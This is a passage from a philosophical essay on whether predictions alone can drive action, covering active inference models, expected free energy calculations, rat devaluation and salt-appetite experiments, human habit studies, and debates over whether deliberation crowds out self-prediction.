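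Andy Clark defended this view at length in *Beyond desire?* (2019). In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) give the example of someone who wants a cup of coffee in the morning. On Clark's account, she predicts that she is already drinking it. The prediction is false, and her brain reduces the error by predicting, and so bringing about, the steps that lead to coffee. The prediction is like a belief because it represents what she would observe if she acted, and like a desire because it makes her act. How strongly it moves her depends on its precision, which varies with her needs and surroundings.

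Andy Clark thinks that this theory is no worse placed than its rivals to explain why some possibilities move us and others don't. That seems fair, since a theory with separate utilities also has to explain why a glass of water is worth more to someone who is thirsty. But Kiverstein and colleagues also ask why a precise prediction should move anyone at all. If you are sure that your neighbour's house is blue and then find that it is green, you change your mind rather than repaint the house. Clark could answer that the sight of the house outweighs your expectation, whereas your expectation of coffee persists despite the sight of an empty cup. But you may have been just as sure about the house as about the coffee, so something other than confidence must make the coffee prediction persist.

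### The dark room

An agent that only reduced prediction error could apparently succeed by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there, since it would predict darkness and always be right. People do not live like this, so critics conclude that something else must motivate them.

One reply is that the critics misunderstand "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that how surprising a situation is depends on the agent's model of the world. A dark room is easy to predict once you are in it, but you would find it very surprising to spend your life there. Lundh (2026) accepts this reply in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the 2022 textbook of that name by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. Lundh repeats Friston's remark that some animals do live in caves, because they have evolved models that suit caves.

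A creature could also learn to expect the dark. To explain why it would still leave the room, theorists suppose that it has fixed expectations of being well fed, warm and healthy. As it gets hungry, its prediction error grows, and because it cannot give up the expectation of being fed, it can reduce the error only by going out to eat. Theorists call such expectations optimistic priors, where a prior is a probability the agent assigns before seeing the evidence. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the name because a creature that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" by this standard, since it too would expect to end up where it characteristically lives.

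The replies show that the theory does not imply that everyone would seek out a dark room, by adding expectations that do not change with the evidence. A hungry animal in a barren place has to keep expecting food, which Wanja Wiese describes as a systematic misrepresentation of its environment. An expectation of a full stomach that persists however hungry the animal gets and makes it look for food fits Michael Smith's definition of a desire.

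### Klein's dilemma

The philosopher Colin Klein asked in 2018 why a starving creature should look for food when it could instead drop the prediction that it eats when hungry. One reply is that this prediction is an optimistic prior, which the creature cannot revise. In 2020 Klein argued that this reply creates a new problem, because people have to learn what is worth pursuing.

Suppose you predict that you drink water when you are thirsty. For this prediction to make you drink, it must persist despite contrary evidence. Otherwise, after an afternoon of thirst with nothing to drink, you might just conclude that you don't drink when thirsty. But if you learn that the tap water is contaminated, you need to give the prediction up. The prediction must therefore persist despite evidence if it is to cause action, while remaining open to revision so that you can learn.

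The prediction could be that you drink water when thirsty unless it is contaminated. But it would also need exceptions for fasting, for water that belongs to someone else, and for countless other situations, including many you have never encountered. Klein thinks it implausible that people have such complicated predictions. In the simpler belief-desire explanation, you keep your beliefs about where water comes from but stop wanting to drink it from the tap.

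Defenders can reply that only a few very general expectations have to be fixed. You might always expect to be well hydrated but revise your predictions about how. This works for thirst, but Kiverstein and colleagues point out that people also seek thrills that endanger their lives, which a fixed expectation of survival doesn't explain. They therefore count habits and skills, such as drinking coffee in the morning, among the expectations that get priority. But people can give up coffee, as Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge, so the dilemma still applies to these expectations.

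Another possible solution uses Andy Clark's idea of shifting precision. When you hear about the contamination, your brain could lower the precision of the prediction that you drink from the tap, and that prediction would no longer make you drink. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, object that the theory then has to explain what adjusts precision at the right moments. If you adjust it to suit what you want, the explanation presupposes the desire it was supposed to replace. If an automatic process adjusts it, that process has to follow the same rules of inference as everything else in the theory, and nobody has shown in detail how it would.

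Junker and colleagues also think this version of the theory cannot explain how anyone chooses between equally good options, because two equally precise predictions would leave the agent stuck. This objection is weaker, since random activity in the nervous system could break the tie, as it could for the shopper with her identical tins. Junker and colleagues reply that there would then have been no tie, but the options would still be equally good.

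### Where the hand is and where it should be

Yon and colleagues argue that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire. When you reach for a mug, your brain has to represent that your hand is by your side and that it should be on the mug, and a single prediction about your hand cannot represent both. Changing the prediction's precision doesn't help, because giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. A prediction weighted heavily enough to function as a desire is therefore cut off from the evidence it would need to function as a belief.

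If that were so, people should be poor at following their own movements, but they correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Speakers also adjust their speech when experimenters alter the sound of their voice and play it back to them less than 50 milliseconds later. Yon and colleagues add the case of drug users who crave substances they do not expect to enjoy.

A defender of the claim that predictions alone produce action can give predictions in different senses different roles. In the model that Bradshaw and colleagues describe, a speaker's brain can hold a proprioceptive prediction fixed while it revises its prediction of what she will hear. Yon and colleagues could accept this, since they allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires. They argue that the brain must draw the distinction at some level, and giving the two predictions different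 roles grants much of their point. They also note that newer models, which make separate predictions about the world and about possible actions, might reintroduce the distinction.

### Scoring a course of action

Friston and colleagues introduced a model of this newer kind in 2015. It adds a way for the agent to compare courses of action, called policies, by what it would observe if it followed them. Each policy π gets a score G(π), its expected free energy:

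G(π) = risk(π) + ambiguity(π)

risk(π) = Σ Q(o|π) × ln[Q(o|π) / C(o)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Q(o|π) is the probability of an outcome if the agent follows the policy, which makes it a conditional prediction. C(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to the outcome. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred ones, and is zero when they match exactly. Ambiguity measures how poor a guide the agent's observations would be to the state of the world. Lower scores are better, and the agent turns them into weights with a function called a softmax:

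weight(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

where the sum runs over all the policies π′ that the agent is considering.

Suppose an agent can enter a random room in the east wing of a building, where 80% of the rooms are red, or in the west wing, where 20% are. The other rooms are blue. The colours are easy to see, so ambiguity is zero for both policies. The agent's preferences give red a probability of 0.9. The risk of going east is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04, and the risk of going west is about 1.36. If the preferences instead give red a probability of 0.1, the risk is about 1.36 for going east and 0.04 for going west.

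| | East wing | West wing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of red | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Risk when the preferred chance of red is 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Resulting weight | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Risk when the preferred chance of red is 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Resulting weight | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The predictions are the same in both cases and only C differs, just as only utility differed between the courier and the traveller.

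Ambiguity matters when observations are unreliable. If every room in the east wing had a lamp that flickered at random, showing red 80% of the time, the risk of going east would still be 0.04, but ambiguity would add about 0.50. For the agent that prefers red, the weight of the east wing would then fall from 0.79 to 0.69. An agent with no preferences would choose whichever policy it expected to be most informative. This gives the theory another answer to the dark-room problem, since Friston points out that the first thing people do in a dark room is turn on the light.

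C is also closely related to utility. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its preferred probability, which gives red a value of −0.11 and blue −2.30. Going east then has an expected utility of −0.54 and going west −1.86. Minimising risk differs slightly from maximising expected utility. A third wing with only red rooms would have an expected utility of −0.11, higher than the east wing's, but its risk would also be higher, at 0.11 compared with 0.04. An agent that minimises risk aims for nine red rooms in ten rather than as many as possible. The difference disappears as the preferred chance of red approaches 1.

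### Desire under another name

Junker and colleagues argue that these newer models contain desires, whatever their inventors call them. In the usual version, the agent stores its knowledge in two tables, one for what it would observe in each state of the world and one for how its actions change that state. It stores its preferred outcomes in a third table. Experience changes the first two, but the third usually stays as the programmer set it.

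Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but explores an environment where everything is blue. The agent learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Since its preferences guide its choice of policy and do not change as it learns about the world, Junker and colleagues conclude that these preferences play the full role that Hume's followers assign to desires.

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston disagree in their textbook, writing that their approach "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". On their view, an agent that prefers red has an implicit belief that it will find red, and chooses whatever policy would best fulfil that belief. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here is a technical term for any assignment of probabilities to a set of states. Such an assignment can represent what an agent wants as well as what it expects.

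The agent in the building shows that they are right. It predicts red with a probability of 0.8 if it goes east and 0.2 if it goes west, and it has no other options. Whatever it thinks it will do, its overall probability of seeing red must lie between those two numbers. If it gives going east a probability of 0.79 and going west 0.21, the overall probability is about 0.67. A preferred probability of 0.9 would therefore be incoherent as a prediction, but it makes sense as a goal. Lundh makes a similar point about the textbook, which says that a good fit between a model and the world has both a descriptive and a prescriptive side. If so, preferences cannot be reduced to beliefs, because prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions.

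Researchers have also simulated agents that revise their preferences in response to evidence, as they do their predictions. In simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues in 2021, an agent first explored its environment and then learned to prefer whatever it observed most often. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a visitor to an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must like it, and eats it for the rest of his life. People can dislike a dish after one bite, however often they have seen it on the menu. The simulations suggest that preferences must depend on something other than how often things happen, such as how food tastes.

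In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) accept that the mathematics contains no term for desire, but distinguish the mathematical description of an agent from the psychological one. Preferred outcomes are beliefs in the mathematical description and play the role of desires in the psychological one. They also answer Yon and colleagues by separating two kinds of prediction error. One concerns the current state of the world and corrects perception. The other concerns the difference between the outcomes a policy would bring and those the agent prefers, and it drives action.

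This is convincing, but it supports most of the critics' case. If the two descriptions fit together because one part of the model functions as desire, the model does not explain action by prediction alone. Junker and colleagues differ from Smith and colleagues mainly in insisting that preferences also need their own way of learning. Defenders of a predictions-only theory can still argue that the free energy principle applies to everything that persists and does not include goals. Junker and colleagues reply that the principle may mean only that such things behave as if they minimised free energy, which leaves open what produces that behaviour.

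Several recent papers on building such agents take separate preferences for granted. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes a way to measure agency in AI systems, says the approach explicitly preserves the distinction between belief and desire. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) says researchers have largely overlooked how to specify the preferences and how they affect what an agent learns. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), the main difference between active inference and a related method called control as inference is that active inference puts reward into the agent's probabilities for outcomes, while control as inference adds separate variables that mark behaviour as optimal. In both methods, a designer has to supply something that the agent could not get by predicting better.

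### Whether the model decides

Separate preferences settle whether choice needs values, but they leave open whether a decision is a belief about one's own future. The weights of 0.79 and 0.21 in these models are the agent's own probabilities for what it will do (its act credences), so a cognitivist could say that the agent decides by forming them.

But the weights, like expected utilities, do not determine a choice without a further rule, such as following the policy with the highest weight or picking one at random in proportion to the weights. Junker and colleagues consider two candidates for intention in these models. One, from Friston, is a prior belief that the agent will bring about some hidden state of the world. The other is the policy the agent has selected. Neither obviously constrains later planning in the way Bratman says intentions do, and Junker and colleagues leave open whether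 the models need a third kind of state.

### Feeling as the source of desire

Kiverstein and colleagues think both sides overlook feeling. Smith and colleagues compare three people who want ice cream, one strongly, one weakly and one not at all, and explain the difference by the size of the prediction error between having no ice cream and having some. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why a large error should make anyone go and get ice cream. They answer that eating it matters to the person, and that people feel how much things matter through their bodies. Hunger and cold, for example, are felt signs that the body is departing from the state it needs to be in, and these feelings raise the precision of the predictions that would correct this. This account of how needs get priority is plausible, but it makes feeling a response to departures from certain fixed expectations, which still have to come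 from somewhere other than the evidence.

In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues that the distinction between belief and desire is unnecessary. He notes that bacteria respond to chemicals automatically, whereas a honeybee can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off to look for food. Once animals can put off acting, they need some way to tell which actions are worth taking. On Krupnik's theory, they do this by keeping track of their feelings, which improve when prediction errors shrink faster and worsen when the errors shrink more slowly. At the top level is what he calls raw desire, a conscious expectation of feeling better, which raises the precision of policies expected to fulfil it. On this view, wanting a sweet is expecting to feel better by eating it.

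Precision can represent how strong a desire is. If the agent in the building doubled the precision of its policies, so that each score counted twice, the weight of the east wing would rise from 0.79 to 0.93. But no increase in precision would make the agent go west, because precision exaggerates the differences between scores and cannot reverse them. Reversing the agent's preference would reverse them. Krupnik's theory therefore depends on what the agent expects at the top level. An expectation of feeling better that persists through a long illness is no more responsive to evidence than an expectation of a full stomach.

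Krupnik also links raw desire to the default mode network, a set of brain areas that are most active when people are not attending to the outside world. If he is right, activity there should come before a desire for a particular goal and the dopamine release that goes with it. He knows of no data that show this, but he thinks a brain-imaging study could look for it.

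## Experiments that separate predicting an outcome from wanting it

Psychologists can test whether animals have anything like the preferences in theorists' models. They change how much an outcome is worth to an animal without changing what it has learned about how to get that outcome. If the animal then behaves differently, something besides its prediction of which actions produce the outcome must be guiding it.

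### Pressing for food that has become disgusting

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made half the rats ill after eating the earned food and the other half ill after eating the free food, which gave the two groups equally strong aversions. When the rats were later tested with a lever that no longer delivered food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

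No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn afresh that pressing led to something nasty. They had learned separately that the lever brings this food and that this food is now disgusting, and they had to combine the two. Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.1, and a pellet is worth 10 before the illness and −5 after it. The expected utility of a press falls from 1 to −0.5, although the probability of a pellet is still 0.1.

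Someone who thinks that predictions alone produce action can answer that the rats had learned to predict illness after the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments that tested this. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session, and an injection then made them ill. If they had simply learned that sugar signals illness, they should have pressed less in the next test. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before that test and found that it now disgusted them. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) call this incentive learning in *Motivational control of goal directed action*.

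Rats also have to learn how their needs affect the value of a drink. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained 28 rats to press a lever for a flavoured solution when they were not thirsty. In a test without the solution, thirst made them press more only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. When the lever delivered the solution again, thirsty rats worked hard for it whether or not they had that experience.

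These results count against the idea that the rats were just predicting illness, but they don't rule out that the rats were predicting disgust. A rat that tastes the sugar again gets evidence of how it will taste next time, so it may press less because it predicts disgust. But this would explain the change only if the rat were also disposed to avoid disgust, and predicting disgust does not by itself give the rat that disposition.

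Robert Rescorla found in the 1990s that rats could work less for a food after a single illness, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues think that whether rats need to taste the food again depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill straight after the session, and half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and did not affect the second. Value therefore seems to influence behaviour in at least two ways, only one of which requires the animal to experience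 the new value first.

### When practice makes value irrelevant

Practice can make an action insensitive to the value of its outcome. In 1982, Christopher Adams found that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before. Psychologists call the second kind of pressing a habit: the situation triggers the response regardless of how much the animal now values the outcome. Habits depend on neither the prediction of the food nor its value, so they do not show that predicting an outcome is enough for action.

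Someone who thinks intentional action needs only predictions could say that a rat with a habit predicts from its past behavior that it will press the lever, and that this prediction makes it press. Something similar might be true of Bratman's cyclist when he rides past the bookshop out of habit. But he rides past because he has forgotten what he meant to do, so the theory would fit cases like this better than cases where people clearly act on purpose.

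Long practice does not always produce habits, even in rats. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it when they had just drunk some. Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day's practice cut back. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failures to produce habits through extra practice in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), and two other teams could not replicate Tricomi's result.

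Those two teams found that most people did not adjust their responses even after one day's practice, and suggested that these people had already formed habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of them still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat it during the test, and might have wanted to save it for later. The researchers therefore used money instead. For one or three days, 107 students pressed keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, which increased their pay. The students then learned that one of the two would reduce their pay.

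Both groups pressed much less for the item that had lost its value. A statistical analysis classed 71 of the students as adjusting strongly, 31 of the 55 with one day's practice and 40 of the 52 with three. If anything, practice seemed to make people more responsive to value. Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the two items as closer in pleasantness (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker correlations of the same kind, 0.20 and 0.28, in the data from the two earlier teams. Correlations of this size suggest that failed devaluation explains some of the apparent habits but probably not all of them.

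In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) left the reward's value unchanged and instead changed the effect of responding, so that a response now prevented the reward. They found no evidence of habits in three experiments with up to three days of practice.

Habits may appear only when people have too little time to think. Several experiments have found that people who must respond within a fraction of a second revert to a practised response even after learning a new one. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, had people practise responses for six days, then tested two groups under the same time pressure. One group had to withhold responses that led to a devalued outcome, and the other had to replace some of its practised responses with new ones. The two tests gave different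 results, so they may not measure the same thing.

### A sudden taste for salt

Devaluation usually gives an animal a new experience of the outcome, so it is hard to rule out that the animal's prediction has changed. Robinson and Berridge (2013) avoided this problem in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They put 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

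The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever came out again without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less drawn to the salt lever.

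The lever predicted intense saltiness throughout, and the rats had only ever found that taste disgusting. If a cue's attraction depended only on how good its past results had been, they should have kept away. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model in which the body's current state adjusts the learned value. Leaving aside rewards further in the future, the attraction of a cue is

attraction = r + log κ

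where r is the value the animal has learned and κ represents its current state. Suppose r is −2 for the salt lever. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the attraction is −2. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 50, the attraction becomes −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, and the rat approaches. Since the other levers became no more attractive, the adjustment must apply to salt in particular. The rats must therefore have remembered that the lever led to salt, and not merely that it led to something bad.

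Someone who thinks prediction is enough to explain action can say that the rats began to predict that salt would taste good. That prediction would have been correct, because when they received the solution later that day, they reacted to it much as they did to sugar. But nothing in their experience supported the prediction, so it would have to come from an inborn mechanism that responds to what the body needs, and such a mechanism would function as a desire. Saying instead that the rats always expect to have enough sodium leads to the same difficulty as the fixed expectations in active inference.

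The experiment is also limited as evidence about intentional action because gnawing the lever did not produce salt. The rats were attracted to a signal for something they needed rather than choosing a means to get it.

Another puzzle is that they did not have to taste the salt in their new state, whereas thirsty rats had to taste a drink before they would work harder for it. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general estimate of how well things are going, which changes only with experience. The other kind concerns particular bodily events, such as an imminent taste of salt, and inborn circuits respond to these predictions according to the body's current state. Predictions of this second kind fade quickly if there is a delay or distraction. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds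 and the salt came as the lever withdrew, but a rat that presses a lever for a drink still has to walk to the dispenser and open a flap.

This fits Balleine and colleagues' finding that the action closest to the reward changed first. Byrnes also retells a story about Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. On Byrnes's account, predictions play a large part in producing behaviour, but the salt-deprived rats' specific prediction stayed the same while their inborn response to it changed. He offers this as a framework for explaining the results, and it would need its own experiments to test it.

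### Craving without expecting pleasure

Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting", being drawn to something, from "liking", enjoying it. In their experiment, both increased together. The salt lever alone made more than 80% of the rats move their tongues and paws as they do when they taste something pleasant. This result therefore does not rule out the theory that animals want whatever they predict they will enjoy.

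The drug users Yon and colleagues cite are better evidence against that theory, because they crave what they do not expect to enjoy. One explanation is that repeated use makes the brain's motivational system overreact to anything associated with the drug, so wanting increases without a matching increase in pleasure. Yon and colleagues also mention people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

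One reply is that these people expect relief from withdrawal or anxiety, even if they do not expect pleasure. This may be true of many cravings, so addiction provides less clear evidence than the salt experiment. Another reply is that a craving is a confident prediction that one will take the drug. A patient on a locked ward can crave a drug while being sure that she will not get it, which counts against this reply.

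### Whether the brain has a single scale of value

An animal could have desires without ranking everything it wants on one scale. Many neuroscientists believe the brain does have such a scale, which they call a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reviews brain-imaging studies in which activity in certain regions rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and many other things. This activity also helps predict how people trade these things off. But a brain region can track value without being needed for choice. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off one region often linked to value did not alter rats' choices.

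Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain may often select actions without calculating their values. One of their examples is the policy gradient, a type of learning algorithm that gives each action a probability, then raises the probability of actions followed by more reward and lowers the others. In rock, paper, scissors, it would learn to play each move a third of the time. Those probabilities specify how often to play each move without estimating its value.

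Sripada replies that the algorithm still needs a common scale while it is learning, because it has to add up different rewards to work out how much to adjust each probability. This seems right, but it still allows for an agent that consults no values when it acts. Such an agent would behave like an overtrained rat. If it learned away from the lever that the food was disgusting, it would keep pressing until it had received the food and adjusted its probabilities. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less before that could happen, so they cannot have relied only on such a policy.

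Hayden and Niv also point out that people often use rules of thumb instead of calculating values, and critics of the common currency add that people's preferences can shift with irrelevant features of the situation. Sripada answers that people may use value to choose between rules of thumb, and that a quantity in the brain need not obey the axioms of economic theory. This dispute matters less to the claim that predictions alone produce action, because a rat that lacks sodium may still want salt even if it cannot compare salt with safety on any scale.

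The salt experiment is the strongest evidence here that value can change while the prediction of an outcome stays the same. But neither it nor the devaluation experiments show a separate act of choosing. Adams and Dickinson's rats may have pressed less because what they expected no longer attracted them, and Hume or the early Davidson would need nothing more to explain the change. To detect a decision, an experimenter would have to compare individuals with the same predictions and the same values, only some of whom had decided. Cheng and colleagues' navigation game comes closer, because people kept heading for their first destination after the other destination had become the better choice.

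## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

Someone watching another player in the navigation game could estimate how likely she was to head for each destination. Some philosophers hold that the player herself could not do this while still making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave it the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. They hold that people can have credences (degrees of belief) about what others will do and what each of their own options would lead to, but should have none about which of their present options they will take. Levi also allows people credences about their own later choices.

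If Spohn and Levi are right, deciding is not a special case of predicting oneself. Ratoff's deliberators work out from evidence what they are about to do, which would be incompatible with deliberating. A cognitivist could still say that a decision ends in a belief about what one will do, since Spohn and Levi only rule out having credences about one's acts before deciding.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, people who are choosing cannot be certain that they will take a given option, or that they won't. On the strong thesis, they cannot assign it any probability. Hieronymi's happy cases, in which people are certain of a choice they have yet to make, would refute both. But a defender can say that those people have already decided, so the arguments for the strong thesis need to be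 examined separately.

### A bet on your own choice

Suppose you can go left or right and do not care which. Someone offers you a bet that costs $7 and pays $10 if you go left. You buy it, go left and gain $3. If the bet had instead paid $10 for going right, you would have bought it, gone right and gained the same $3.

Bets are a standard way to measure credences. Buying a bet that pays $10 if it rains for $7 normally makes sense only if you think the chance of rain is at least 0.7, so a person who buys it has a credence of at least 0.7 in rain. By the same reasoning, your purchases imply a credence of at least 0.7 that you will go left and at least 0.7 that you will go right. Since you cannot go both ways, the two credences should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to at least 1.4.

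Spohn's explanation is that people who bet on their own acts look at the gain and ignore the odds. In an example based on Rabinowicz's, you prefer going right and would go left only for a gain of more than $4. You would take a bet that you will go left if it costs $10 and pays $15, a gain of $5, but refuse one that costs $4 and pays $6, a gain of $2. Both bets have the same odds, so if your credence in going left determined which bets you took, you would take both or refuse both.

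In Levi's version, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007), if you prefer to go left, you can safely pay up to $10 for a bet that pays $10 if you go left, because you can go left and get your money back. If prices measure credences, you are therefore certain that you will go left. Levi holds that an option is not open to you if you are certain you will not take it. Going right would then stop being an option before you had rejected it, as would every inferior option in any other choice, and principles of rational choice would have no options to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that people should not have credences about which option they will take while they are still deciding.

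The decision theorist James Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument does not show that act credences "are incoherent, only that they are difficult to measure" (quoted in Liu and Price (2019), *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*). This seems right about the $7 bets. The offer of a bet on left gives you a reason to go left, so it raises your credence that you will. The offer of a bet on right does the same for right. Either credence can be above 0.7 once you have the matching offer, even if both were 0.5 before. The total of 1.4 comes from adding credences you would have in two different situations.

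Hájek gives a similar example that involves no choice. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would expect to lie awake worrying. A bet measures a belief poorly whenever placing it changes how likely the event is.

Rabinowicz also objects that Levi shows only that you would be willing to buy the bet and go left, not that you would buy the bet on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answered in 2007 that such doubt cannot arise here, because going left is up to you and you can choose the bet and the action together. You could consider the bet on its own only if you were predicting your action without deliberating about it.

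Levi's answer describes the choice fairly, but it weakens the argument. The more control you have over whether the bet wins, the less your price shows about what you believed before the offer. Levi also concedes that his argument assumes credences are betting rates. He allows that people could coherently have act credences that they didn't use to calculate the value of their options, but he thinks such credences would be useless.

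Rabinowicz tries to show that act credences could still have some connection with betting. Suppose you must agree on a price for a $10 bet on your going left, with no idea whether you will have to buy the bet or sell it. A buyer would gain by going left and a seller by going right, so agreeing gives you no new reason to do either. If your credence in going left is 0.6, the bet is worth $6 to you. You would expect to lose $1 as the buyer at $7, or as the seller at $5. If you guard against the worst case, you will agree only to $6, which reveals your credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever completely ignorant of which side they will take, so nobody could use this as a practical test.

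### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn has a simpler argument that does not depend on measurement. He writes that a decision maker "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". If people's credences about their own acts make no difference to what they choose, there seems to be no reason to suppose that they have such credences.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) answers that people can have attitudes they do not use in choosing. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may prefer sunshine to rain, though the weather is not up to her and the preference doesn't affect her choice. People also seem able to compare the probabilities of their options. While choosing a drink at a restaurant, you can judge that you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine and then port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. Rabinowicz adds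 that such judgements save time, since you need not think for long about an unattractive option you are unlikely to take.

Hájek makes three replies to Levi's argument about rational choice. People need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may not yet know which option is rational, because they are still deliberating about that. And someone who is certain that she will not order the white wine can still order it. These replies are convincing. Levi's conclusion follows only if "available" means "not ruled out by what I believe", but people usually mean that they could do the thing if they chose to.

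Other arguments for the thesis appeal to agency. Huw Price has argued that, from her own perspective, an agent has no evidence about how she will choose. Hájek answers that she has her past choices and perhaps a slight leaning towards one option that nobody else can detect. Price has also argued that her authority over her own action overrides anyone's predictions. Hájek replies that, in that case, the onlookers should do without credences, since she has better information than they do. Jennie Louise describes a third argument, on which people who predict their own actions treat themselves as objects pushed around by causes. But friends can predict what you will do by imagining themselves in your position, without denying that you are free.

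The thesis also creates a problem for a person's other beliefs. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would give him the same credence that he will go. He would therefore have to give up any credence about her worrying while he decides, and form one again afterward.

### Resolving to do something difficult

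In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek has refuted the wrong thesis, because choosing a wine is too easy a case to show what is troubling about predicting oneself. Someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions and is considering a marathon seems to face a dilemma. If she believes she will keep up the training, she ignores her record, but if she believes she won't, it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to do it. Vavova thinks women who want to become philosophers have the same problem, since by one estimate women hold only 16.6% of full-time philosophy posts.

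Drawing on Marušić, Vavova answers that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The runner may bet on herself at a bookmaker's odds, but while deciding she should not treat her record like the odds of a lottery. Vavova suggests that the runner's credence in her own success could be higher than the statistics indicate, or that the statistics could count as weaker evidence when the outcome is up to her.

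The runner can have a credence under both suggestions, so they do not support Spohn and Levi. Keeping up the training also depends on many later choices, and Levi allows people to predict those. Vavova's cases concern how much weight people should give their own record. White's rule against exploiting one's own expected failings does not require people to raise their credence above what the evidence supports.

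### Toast for breakfast

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend what they take to be the sound core of the thesis. They start from Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather rather than your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the rain. Liu and Price think that when you are deciding, you similarly look through the question of what you will do to the question of what to do.

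In their example, the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. You can answer the second question by considering your habits. Another morning, she asks whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it today. The second question now seems to repeat the first, because you would normally answer both by deciding. On this view, deliberating about a present choice keeps you from predicting it from evidence about yourself, but you can still know what you will do by deciding.

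Liu and Price also reply to Hájek's objection that credences should not vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is now thinking over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. They suggest that people deliberating are similarly between credences. The comparison is imperfect because Miss Marple has new evidence, whereas someone can start deliberating without learning anything. Liu and Price rely on transparency to explain that difference.

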